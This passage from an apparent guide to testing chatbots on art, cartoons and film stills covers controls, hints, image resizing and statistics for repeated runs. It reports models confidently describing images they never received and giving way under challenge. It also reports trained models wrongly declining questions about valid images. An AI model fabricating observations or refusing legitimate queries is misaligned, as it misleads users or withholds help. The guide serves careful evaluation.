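Attribution is easy to check, but a tester has to ask about wrong artists as well as the right one. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, showed six models nearly 40,000 paintings by 128 artists. For each painting, they asked in one prompt whether it was a real painting by its actual artist, and in another whether it was a real painting by a different artist chosen at random. Pixtral-12B tended to answer "yes" to both questions, and GPT-4.1-mini tended to answer "no" to both. The best two models answered each question correctly more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

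Fu and colleagues also tested AI-generated imitations. GPT-4.1-mini rejected more than 95 percent of those made with one image generator. If they had not also tested real paintings, this would have looked like an ability to detect fakes. The wording of the question may explain some of the model's caution, because a model could take "a real painting" to mean the original canvas rather than a photograph of it.

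Telling an original from a skilled copy is even harder. *CArtBench* showed models ten pairs, each containing a genuine Chinese work and a close imitation. The models picked the genuine work in four to six pairs, about the same as chance.

Style labels have the same problem as artists' names. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose among five modern styles, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three most abstract styles and for all five together.

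| Style | GPT-5 | Qwen3 | Molmo2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 71 | 73 | 90 | 99 |
| Color Field | 49 | 41 | 67 | 9 |
| Minimalism | 89 | 83 | 57 | 24 |
| All five modern styles | 74 | 73 | 65 | 29 |

LLaVA-1.5 recognised almost every Abstract Expressionist painting, but mainly because it gave nearly every picture the same one or two labels. GPT-5 correctly identified only half of the Color Field paintings, which are dominated by large areas of colour. Some of those mistakes may be defensible, since art historians often treat Color Field painting as a branch of Abstract Expressionism.

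The study mainly aimed to find out whether models and art historians rely on the same features. The team cut each painting into 16 patches and recorded Qwen3's internal activity as it named the style of each patch. They broke this activity down into 128 recurring patterns, which they called concepts. To see what a concept meant, they looked at the 24 patches that activated it most strongly. One concept, for example, brought together hazy skies and loose brushwork.

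Six art historians on the research team rated 93 of the 128 concepts (73 percent) as at least moderately coherent. They then looked at 50 paintings, each with three concepts. Some were concepts that Qwen3 associated with the painting and its predicted style, and others were random, but the historians did not know which were which. They judged 53 of Qwen3's 75 concepts (71 percent) relevant to its prediction and rejected more than 90 percent of the random ones. The concepts also seem to affect the model's decisions. Blurring the four patches of a painting most closely linked to the correct style generally lowered the model's confidence in that style more than blurring four random patches.

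This is good evidence that Qwen3 often uses features that an art historian would accept. It is weaker evidence about abstract art, because the 50 paintings seem to have come from five older styles, from the Northern Renaissance to Realism. The historians also found that the model sometimes relied too much on subject matter, for example by linking trees and forests with Romanticism. A model that depends on such clues may have more trouble with abstract paintings, which don't show recognizable objects.

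Tests of the newest models have mostly used figurative art, and they suggest that a model can have learned a fact about art and still fail to use it. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 questions from Italian school exercises on Renaissance painting and from American art history exams. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got about 95 percent of the single-answer multiple-choice questions right. When asked to find the wrong words in a text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.2 percent, although Sonnet had also done well on multiple choice.

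A tester can adapt the error-finding task to abstract art by writing an accurate description of the grey painting, changing "upper edge" to "lower edge", and asking the chatbot whether the description contains any mistakes. They also try the accurate version in another conversation, in case the chatbot reports mistakes in every description.

### Matching texts to paintings

An interpretation may contain no factual errors and still be so general that it fits any painting. A matching test can reveal this. The tester chooses six little-known abstract paintings and asks the chatbot to interpret each one, using the same question in a new conversation each time. The tester then removes any titles and artists' names and shuffles the answers. A reader who has not seen the conversations tries to match the six answers to the six paintings.

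There are $6! = 720$ ways to pair the texts with the paintings, and a reader who guesses is equally likely to choose any of them. The number of ways to get exactly $k$ right is

$$\binom{6}{k} D_{6-k},$$

where $D_m$ is the number of ways to arrange $m$ texts so that none is with its own painting. There are 15 ways to choose which four texts are right, and the other two must then be swapped, so 15 arrangements have exactly four right. Nobody can get exactly five right, because the sixth text would then be right too.

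| Number right | Ways to get exactly this many | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 15 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 135 | 26.5% |
| 1 | 264 | 63.2% |
| 0 | 265 | 100% |

Four or more right answers is a sensible pass mark, since guessing would produce that many only $16/720$ of the time, or about 2 percent, while two right answers could easily be luck.

A pass shows that the texts depend on the pictures, but the readings may still be poor. "The red band near the top stands for the painter's fear of horses" is absurd, even though it would be easy to match with the grey painting. "The muted palette invites contemplation" is more sensible, but it doesn't help the reader find the right painting if all six have muted colours.

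Six paintings with similar colours, perhaps from one series by the same painter, make a better test. If two were red, two blue and two grey, a reader could use the colour words alone to match each text to the right pair, then guess within the pair. The reader would have an even chance of getting each pair right, and so would get four or more of the six paintings right half the time.

The tester can also make the test stricter by deleting sentences that only describe the painting and keeping those about mood or meaning. If the reader can still match the texts to the paintings, the interpretation itself probably depends on the picture. If the reader fails, the texts may be too vague, or the paintings may be too alike to identify from written interpretations. To find out which, the tester can ask a friend to write six interpretations and see whether the reader can match those.

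Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic version of this test on CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture and a text fit together but can't hold a conversation. CLIP had to match abstract paintings with descriptions that GPT-4.5 had drafted and people had edited. It ranked the correct match first about 70 percent of the time when it started from the text, and 73 percent when it started from the picture. After further training, both figures were about 89 percent. The paper also gives median ranks of 5 and 4 for CLIP before this training, which is impossible if it ranked the correct match first most of the time. If the percentages are correct, descriptions of form, colour, texture and composition are often enough to identify an abstract painting. A reader could then pass the matching test without relying on anything the chatbot wrote about meaning.

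In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe 374 museum objects, then gave the descriptions to an image generator. Another model recognised the correct culture in 55 to 59 percent of the generated pictures, compared with 52 percent of the original photographs. The descriptions seem to have made some objects look more typical of their culture than they were. However, the five models had received catalogue information along with the photographs, which may have helped them name the culture.

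The recognition model named a specific object for only 0.49 percent of the generated pictures. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions convey an object's culture but not which object it is. But the model had correctly identified only about three of the 374 original photographs, so this test could hardly have shown that a description preserved an object's details. Asking a person to pick the original from six similar objects would be a fairer test.

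### Altered copies and random patterns

A tester can also change the painting and see whether the answer changes. Turning the grey painting upside down moves the red band near the lower edge, so a chatbot that still puts the band at the top has misread the layout. The tester should show each version in a new conversation and crop out any signature, which would reveal that the picture is upside down.

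Changing a colour tests the chatbot's reasons. If it says that a painting feels threatening because a band is red, the tester can make the band green and ask again. If the chatbot now says that the painting feels threatening because of the green, the colour was probably not the real reason for its first answer. If it instead points to the band's position near the edge both times, it may have a consistent reading that doesn't depend on colour. The mood need not change with every change to the picture, but the chatbot's reasons should fit the version on the screen.

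As with film stills, home-made or little-known pictures work best. If a tester alters a famous painting, a chatbot that recognises it may describe the original from memory and miss the change.

The last check is to show the chatbot an image that nobody composed, such as a blank rectangle or a grid of squares coloured by rolling dice, and ask the same neutral question, such as "What, if anything, does this picture express?" The chatbot fails if it describes brushstrokes or layers of paint that the image does not have. Offering an interpretation isn't automatically a failure, because people find meanings in inkblots too, and some artists have exhibited blank canvases.

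The tester can then compare the chatbot's answers about the dice pattern and the painting. If the chatbot finds tension beneath a calm surface in both, that phrase should not count in its favour as an interpretation of the painting. A remark about how the red band unsettles the grey below it could still count, because the dice pattern has no such band.

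## Asking the question and recording the conditions

Suppose a tester has a film still of a man at the left edge of an otherwise empty room and asks a chatbot, "Why did the director leave half of the picture empty?" The wording already identifies the empty half and implies that it matters, so the chatbot only has to suggest a reason, such as loneliness.

A neutral version might be "How is this picture framed? Does the framing add anything to the scene, or not? If it does, explain what." The tester can ask the same question about a version with the man in the middle, where the original question would make no sense. If the chatbot doesn't mention the empty half, the tester can ask what is in the right half of the picture, to find out whether the chatbot misread the image or just left the space out of its answer. Ideally, the tester writes this follow-up in advance and grades the first answer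 separately.

"Why is this funny?" has the same fault, because it reveals that there is a joke. The table shows how much four questions about Friedel's tennis court cartoon would reveal.

| Question | What the chatbot learns from it |
|---|---|
| Why is it funny that the bishop's line runs diagonally? | There is a joke, one piece is a bishop, and the joke is in its line |
| What is funny about this cartoon? | There is a joke |
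| Is there a joke in this cartoon, or not? If there is, explain how it works. | There may be a joke |
| What is happening in this picture? | Almost nothing |

The last question gives away the least, but a person might answer it by describing two chess pieces painting a court, without explaining the joke. The question that allows for a "no" is usually better. It still hints at a joke, so the tester needs controls that don't contain one, and can also ask the question in reverse, as Xu and colleagues did with puns.

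### Hints over several turns

A tester who starts with a neutral question can still supply the answer later. In *GPT4*, a 2023 social media thread, Ekenstam called GPT-4 with vision the "perfect" art historian. He showed it a painting, which it described but did not name. He then gave it some context, though he let on less than he knew, and it correctly said the painting showed Queen Christina of Sweden and Gian Rinaldo Monaldeschi. After he supplied the artist's name, GPT-4 identified the painting but got its date, 1853, wrong by two years. It corrected the date when he challenged it.

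Each step made the next answer easier. Christina is a likely guess for any painting of a Swedish queen, and a model that knows the artist's name can recall titles and dates from text about them. The corrected date is also weak evidence, because a chatbot that gives way whenever someone objects would have changed it too. Ekenstam could have checked this by challenging a correct date in another conversation. GPT-4 recognised a more modern picture in the same thread straight away, which is better evidence that it could identify works of art, but not that it could interpret them.

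Hints can still be useful if the tester treats them as part of the test. For the tennis court, the tester could write down two hints and always give them in the same order: first, that the chatbot should think about how the pieces move, and second, that the pieces are painting the lines. The tester can then compare chatbots by how many hints each one needed. If the tester makes up hints in response to each answer, a chatbot that makes more mistakes will also get more help.

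### The prompts behind Google's Gemini video

Google's December 2023 demonstration video, *Hands on with Gemini*, shows how misleading an answer can be when the question is left out. In one scene, as TechCrunch described it, a hand silently makes a series of gestures and Google's model quickly responds, "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!" But Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, wrote that Google had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts.

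*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), an article on Google's developer blog, gives many of the prompts. When Chen, a creative director at Google, showed Gemini only the open hand and asked what it saw, it described a right hand with the fingers spread. It described the fist as a person knocking on a wooden door, and the two extended fingers as a common symbol for the number two. It named the game when he showed it all three pictures together and asked, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game."

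The hint was a big one, because few games involve a flat hand, a fist and two fingers. Chen also changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether Gemini needed the hint or only the other pictures. He could have found out by showing the three pictures together without the hint.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a Fortune conference, saying that "all the prompts and the model responses are real" and that Google had shortened parts for brevity. Even if both statements are true, the video could still mislead viewers, because they saw the responses without the prompts that had produced them. Google linked to Chen's article in the video's description, but TechCrunch pointed out that viewers had to click "more" to see the link.

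Chen's article is much better evidence than the video, because readers can work out what hints each prompt contained. In a shuffling game with three cups, he showed Gemini two example swaps, cups 2 and 3 and then cups 1 and 2, and typed where the ball was after each. Gemini then correctly named the next swap as cups 1 and 3. The examples had used the other two pairs, so a program that ignored the pictures had at least a one-in-three chance of naming the right one. With the right pair, it could work out the ball's new position from the typed text. Chen also says that Gemini sometimes failed when he swapped two empty cups.

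In another prompt, Chen asked how a coin had disappeared, and Gemini answered, "The coin was palmed." That is a standard explanation for a vanishing coin, so a chatbot might well have given it without seeing any pictures. To find out, the tester has to ask the same question without the pictures.

### Answering without the picture

The Noevers asked ChatGPT their question about engine oil without the photograph. In March 2026 a Stanford team published a much larger study of the same kind, *MIRAGE*. The team uses "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image the model never received.

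The team wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, ten in each of 20 categories, including art. They sent the questions, without pictures or other instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time.

Some of the descriptions were very specific. When the team asked which art movement a painting belonged to, Gemini 3 Pro identified a fresco by Giotto, dated it to about 1305 and discussed the shading on the robes. Anyone who read only this answer would have taken it for a careful analysis of a painting. The model also counted 98 people in a crowd. It described a newspaper as Spanish and quoted the names on its front page, but at a lower thinking setting it described the newspaper as Chinese.

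GPT-5 judged the answers and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. This definition is fairly broad, so the 60 percent figure may be somewhat too high, but the examples show that the behaviour is real.

The team also measured how well models do on published benchmarks without the images. Their mirage score is

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

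GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9 percent) in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, without the images. It answered 76.0 percent correctly with them, so its mirage score, the share of accuracy it kept, was 63 percent. Across six benchmarks, the four models tested kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical ones at the upper end.

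These scores are easy to misread because they include lucky guesses. For VQA-RAD, one of the benchmarks, the team used only yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that gets 75 percent of them right with the images would get a mirage score of 67 percent by guessing at random without them. Some of the team's own results also conflict with its claim that the text always contributed more than the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, another medical benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9 percent of the questions correctly without images and 77.8 percent with them, so the images contributed slightly more than half.

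In one experiment, researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the large multimodal models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's makers wrote questions and answers. A tester who writes 20 items in the same style may create similar patterns, for example by always putting the joke in the caption.

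To fix this, the team removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models and three benchmarks, this left about a quarter of the questions and changed the models' order on two benchmarks. Much of the reduction could be due to lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 49 percent of the time ($1 - 0.8^3$). On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. The team says that such scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Someone with 20 home-made items should probably keep them all and discount individual answers instead.

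### Three ways to check that the image mattered

A tester can repeat the question under three conditions, each in a new conversation.

| Control | What the tester sends | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The question alone | Points out that there is no picture |
| Blank image | The question and a plain black rectangle | Points out that the picture is blank |
| Wrong image of the same kind | The question and, for example, a different film still | Describes the new picture, or points out that the question doesn't fit it |

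When the tester leaves the picture out, the question should be worded exactly as in the real test, without saying that the picture is missing or asking for a guess. When the Stanford team told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on most types of question than when they simply left the picture out. Asking for a guess can therefore lead the tester to underestimate how much the chatbot can get from the text.

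The no-image control is the quickest, but it is less useful in a chat app. The team noticed that the companies' apps reported missing images more often than the same companies' models did through an API, an interface that lets software send requests directly to a model. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of this difference. An app that reports the missing picture has passed, but the tester still doesn't know what it could have answered from the question alone. The tester can add that line to the question both with and without the picture, or go on to the other two controls.

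In October, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues tested how ten open-weight models respond to blank and wrong images (*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, 2026). They used 1,000 questions in ten areas, from X-rays to documents and video frames, and asked each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. As released, the models answered as if they had the right image for 45 to 88 percent of the black and wrong images. In a related test, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was shown a black image and asked where the colon was most prominent. It answered that the colon was in the upper right.

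Black images misled this model 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for wrong images of the same kind and 23.7 percent for wrong images of another kind. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which includes no missing or mismatched images and so never rewards a model for declining to answer. After they trained the model to decline in such cases, its failure rate fell to 0.4 percent on black images and 3.5 percent on wrong images of another kind, but only to 24.4 percent on wrong images of the same kind. If a company has trained its chatbot to notice blank images, testing it only with a black rectangle may give a reassuring result that doesn't carry over to real pictures.

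The training also raised the model's rate of wrongly declining to answer about the right image from 2.6 to 14.8 percent. A chatbot that passes every control may just be quick to decline, so the tester should check that it still answers the real items.

These failure rates are probably overestimates. In a sample of answers, people confirmed only about 60 percent of the cases that the judge model had classed as mirages. A judge modelled on the Stanford team's did worse, at 48 percent, but it also counted honest descriptions of a wrong image as mirages, which could not happen in the Stanford study. Answers about wrong images of the same kind are hard for people to judge too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such answers, compared with 13 of 140 about black images. A neutral question, such as the one about framing, makes the judgment easier because the chatbot should describe whatever picture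 it gets.

A tester who rewords the question for the control may get a different result because of the wording alone. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (June 2026) had a language model reword each question four times without changing its meaning. For some questions, this was enough to turn a mirage into an admission that the image was missing, or the reverse.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They trained simple classifiers to detect mirage-like answers from the internal activity of two open models that had received the images. They classed an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, though a model that had used the image could do that too. When a classifier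 could compare two answers to near-identical questions, it identified the mirage-like one 92 percent of the time for one model and 77 percent for the other. On single answers, it was right 72 and 61 percent of the time. The results suggest that something inside the models differs between mirage-like answers and others, but they don't establish that there are two kinds of mirage.

This ambiguity affects every control, so, as with stills from famous films, the tester should credit only details that appear when the picture is there and match it.

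### Which model answered

Anyone repeating a test has to know which model gave the answers, and the name on the screen may not identify it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, the menu option "Latest" leads to GPT-6.2 in the newer menu and to GPT-6 in the older one. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. When paying users reach a limit on the slower "thinking" modes, ChatGPT may continue with another model, so a test of 20 cartoons could begin on one model and end on another.

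The amount of thinking can also change without the tester choosing it. In mid-2026, OpenAI offered business customers an "Auto" setting that switched by itself between answering at once and thinking first. The tester should note the plan, the model's name and the thinking level at the start of the test and check them again at the end.

A company can also change a model without changing its name. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant and told users to expect more measured and grounded answers. Two testers who both wrote "GPT-5.2 Instant" that month could have tested different versions, so the record should include the date. In the API, "chat-latest" refers to whatever model is current in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October. A dated name, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, is a better choice where one is available.

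New versions can change how a model handles pictures as well as its tone. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, before any extra training, Qwen2-VL-7B failed on 69.9 percent of the black and wrong images, and its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, failed on 45.0 percent. InternVL got slightly worse, from 70.7 percent for InternVL3-8B to 76.0 percent for InternVL3.5-8B, so a tester can't assume that a newer model will do at least as well as the old one.

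Often nobody can rerun an old model. The table, drawn from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list by OpenAI, gives the dates when the two companies stop offering some models through their own APIs.

| Model | Last date |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 |

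All of these models except GPT-4o appeared in the Stanford study, which came out in March 2026. Repeating that study exactly will soon be difficult or impossible, although the team used the Claude models through Google's platform, where retirement dates can differ. An app may drop a model much earlier than the API does. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eleven months before the model's last date on the API.

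### What else reaches the model

In a chat app, the model usually receives instructions from the company that the user can't see, and sometimes the user's own saved instructions, along with the picture and the question. A tester who uses the API can leave out such instructions or write them, which makes the test easier to repeat, but the results may not apply to the app that most people use.

Even harmless-looking instructions can change the result. Adding an instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate on the 200 *MIRAGE* questions to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its failure rate, from 44.7 to 89.9 percent. An instruction to decline when the image didn't support the question cut the failure rate to 7 percent, but the model also declined 38 percent of the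 questions about the right image. A tester who adds "look carefully" or "answer in one word" should record it as part of the question, and should clear any saved instructions before starting.

The name of a test can also be a hint. With the images removed, Gemini 3 Pro did better on two benchmarks when the Stanford team included the benchmark's name in the instructions. It is therefore safer not to begin a home-made test with "Here is a New Yorker cartoon".

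Some chatbot apps have a memory that saves information from earlier chats and uses it in new ones. If the tester explained the seal pun yesterday, a correct explanation today may come from that conversation. It is best to turn memory off or use an account where the items have never appeared. Within a conversation, the model also has the earlier pictures. Anthropic's *Vision* guide confirms that Claude can refer back to every image from earlier turns, so the second cartoon in a conversation is not an independent test.

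As with film stills, the tester should turn off web search and image search, since image search might find the page the picture came from. The tester should also check the answer for links or quotations in case the chatbot searched anyway. If the aim is to judge the whole product as people use it, search can stay on, but the tester has to record that it was on.

### The picture that the model receives

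Many services shrink large pictures before the model processes them, by an amount that depends on the model. The table shows what happens to a film still of 3840 × 2160 pixels under the default API settings. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic, and those for the GPT models follow from the limits OpenAI publishes.

| Model | Size after resizing (pixels) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3840 × 2160 |
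| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2048 × 1152 |
| Older Claude models | 1456 × 819 |
| GPT-4o | 1365 × 768 |

A painted line four pixels wide in the original would shrink to about one and a half pixels when resized for an older Claude model. If the joke depends on that line, as in Friedel's cartoon, the model may fail because of the resizing and not because it can't follow the joke. Comparing this model with GPT-6 Astra on the same file would also be unfair.

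Google instead sets a token budget for each picture. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use about 1,120 tokens for an image by default, and developers can choose settings from 280 to 2,240. A frame of video gets only about 70, so uploading a short clip instead of a still gives Gemini a much coarser version of each frame.

The simplest solution is to shrink the picture before uploading it and look at the result. Anthropic recommends this for tasks that involve exact positions, and it suits tests of jokes and film stills too. A widescreen picture of 1344 × 756 pixels is below all the limits in the table. If the tester can still see the line at that size, the model at least receives it. The tester should also avoid repeatedly saving the picture as a JPEG, because Anthropic warns that heavy compression can reduce the model's performance.

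File names are probably a smaller risk. Both companies say that their models don't receive metadata, the hidden information stored with a picture, and OpenAI says the same about file names. But these statements are in guides for developers, and an app with other tools might handle uploads differently. Renaming "bishop-tennis-joke.png" to "item07.png" takes a few seconds and removes the risk.

Some failures come from known limits of the product. OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret upside-down pictures, so a tester who turns an abstract painting upside down has reason to be cautious about the result. Claude refuses to name people in pictures, so a refusal to name an actor doesn't mean it failed to recognise the film.

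### A filled-in record

The most important part of the record is the full transcript, with every question, hint and failed attempt. It shows readers what the tester supplied, which the Gemini video did not, and it may be the only evidence left once the model is retired. The tester should save screenshots as well as text, because ChatGPT's answers can include visuals and interactive elements that a text copy would lose. A tester using an API should also record settings where available, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Anthropic has removed temperature from the newest version of its API. Even with identical settings, the same question can get a different answer, so each run needs its own record.

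The example below is an invented test using the picture of the man at the table. The chatbot's answer looks good at first, but it also mentions empty space when shown a different picture that has none, so its remark about the empty half deserves little credit.

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Picture | A man at the left edge of a room, with two plates on the table and the right half empty |
| Source | The tester's own footage, never online |
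| File | item07.png, 1344 × 756 pixels |
| Question | "How is this picture framed? Does the framing add anything to the scene, or not? If it does, explain what." |
| Date | 4 December 2026 |
| Service | ChatGPT on the web, Plus plan |
| Model | GPT-6.2, Medium thinking, with the same label before and after |
| Instructions | No saved instructions, OpenAI's own unknown |
| Memory | Off, new conversation |
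| Web and image search | Off, no links in the answer |
| Hints | None |
| Answer, in brief | The man is on the left, and the empty space beside him suggests that someone is missing |
| No image | Pointed out that there was no picture |
| Black image | Pointed out that the picture was black |
| Wrong image of the same kind (a woman in a crowded kitchen) | Described the woman and the kitchen, but added that the empty space beside her suggests loss |
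| Transcript | Full text and screenshots of all four conversations, in the folder item07-run1 |

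## Repeating the test and counting the results

The invented record of the man at the table describes a single run. Suppose the tester sends ChatGPT the same picture and question the next morning, in a new conversation with the same settings, and it describes the plates and curtains but not the empty half of the room. A tester who had made only this second run would have reported a failure. To find out how often the chatbot mentions the empty half, the tester has to ask several times, count the results, and work out what conclusions the count supports.

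### Why the answers differ

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of each token. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but the answers often still differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

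The cause is rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0 because it rounds the 0.1 away. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in groups, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, so the answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. When the lab made the calculation independent of group size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

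That fix slows the server. In the lab's own speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut a server's output by 56 percent for everyone in the group, and suggested that this is why companies rarely offer the option.

Rounding matters most when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly changed token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding can also matter more in models that reason before they answer, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

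Chat apps generally don't let users set the temperature, and some reasoning models don't allow it through the API either. Testers lose little by this, since Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. A model that gives the right one-word answer 60 percent of the time at its normal setting would always be right at temperature zero, and one that gives it 40 percent of the time would always be wrong. The score would no longer reflect what people get from the chatbot in normal use.

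### How much they vary

Rounding alone has a small effect on an overall score. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o classified the same 625 images 31 times at temperature zero. Its average accuracy was 74.7 percent, with a margin of error of 0.2 points. Three open models gave identical results every time.

Chat apps at their normal settings vary much more. De Araujo, Cavassin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, used the free web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each chatbot 64 pieces of dental X-rays and asked whether any tooth contained a pulp stone, a small calcification. They submitted every image six times, each time in a new session. ChatGPT gave the same yes-or-no answer all six times for 62.5 percent of the images, and Gemini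 for 37.5 percent. When asked which tooth was affected, Gemini never gave the same answer all six times.

Much of ChatGPT's 62.5 percent agreement could be due to chance, because it said "yes" in only about 12 percent of its runs. A program that said "yes" at random that often would give six matching answers for about 47 percent of the X-rays. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Kappa was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.11 for Gemini.

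Answers were much steadier in other image tests. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice quizzes 20 times each, and kappa was between 0.73 and 0.80. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, which tested models on tubes and lines in chest X-rays, GPT-4o's kappa was between 0.15 and 0.47 depending on the device. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.8 on three of the four devices. It scored 0 on the fourth because it consistently reported the device as absent, so a low kappa doesn't always mean that the answers changed.

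These studies used different tasks, settings and models, so they don't give a single figure that testers can apply to jokes or paintings. They do suggest that five runs are usually enough to see whether a chatbot answers consistently. Han and colleagues found about the same agreement with five runs as with 20.

Repeating a test may not expose a mistake, because a model can give the same wrong answer again. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models could follow paths in a picture, an ability that Friedel's tennis court also requires. Each answer was a sequence of eight colours, so there were many possible wrong answers. Yet when two of GPT-5.4's runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5 percent of the time. For GLM-4.6V, an open model, the figure was 74.3 percent.

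Han and colleagues tested whether agreement between runs indicates that an answer is right. Agreement was a fairly good sign for Gemini 3 Pro but barely better than chance for GPT-4o. *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, a small study from 2026, found that models rated the same photographs of stitches very similarly each time but failed to detect that the trainees had improved.

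An overall score can stay the same while individual answers change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of models that operate a computer, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 percent of tasks in both of two runs, but 17.3 percent of the tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. A claim that a chatbot "reliably" explains something therefore needs a count of the items it explains correctly in every run. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) tested three versions of a system on 43 video clips. The share of clips that each version got right in all three runs was 8.5 to 11.6 percentage points lower than its average accuracy on a single run.

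### What a perfect record supports

If a chatbot explains a joke five times out of five, its true success rate could still be well below 100 percent. The exact 95 percent lower limit is the rate $p_L$ at which a perfect record would happen only 2.5 percent of the time (the other 2.5 percent belongs to the upper limit). For $n$ successes in $n$ tries,

$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.025, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_L = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

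The same calculation gives an upper limit for a chatbot that fails every time.

| Tries | If all succeed, the rate is at least | If all fail, the rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |

One success is therefore almost no evidence of how often the chatbot succeeds. A chatbot that fails about half the time could still get five out of five. A score of 15 out of 20, the pass mark suggested earlier for the tennis court and similar tests, gives a range of about 51 to 91 percent for the chatbot's true success rate.

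The more familiar formula for a margin of error does not work here. It estimates the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, as $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $n$ is the number of tries. With a perfect record, $\hat p = 1$, so the estimated error is zero, even after one try. Miller recommends this formula for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that it understates the uncertainty in small tests. Even with 100 questions, its "95 percent" ranges contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

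They also consider the exact limits in the table a little too cautious. They prefer the Wilson interval, which corrects the usual formula, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. For five out of five, the Bayesian lower limit is 54 percent instead of 48. A hobbyist can use any of these methods, since their results differ little compared with the uncertainty.

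### Screenshots and selective reporting

These limits assume that the tester reports every try. As with demonstrations, reporting only selected tries can hide the failures. A chatbot that explains a joke only 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance ($1 - 0.7^5$) of explaining it at least once in five tries.

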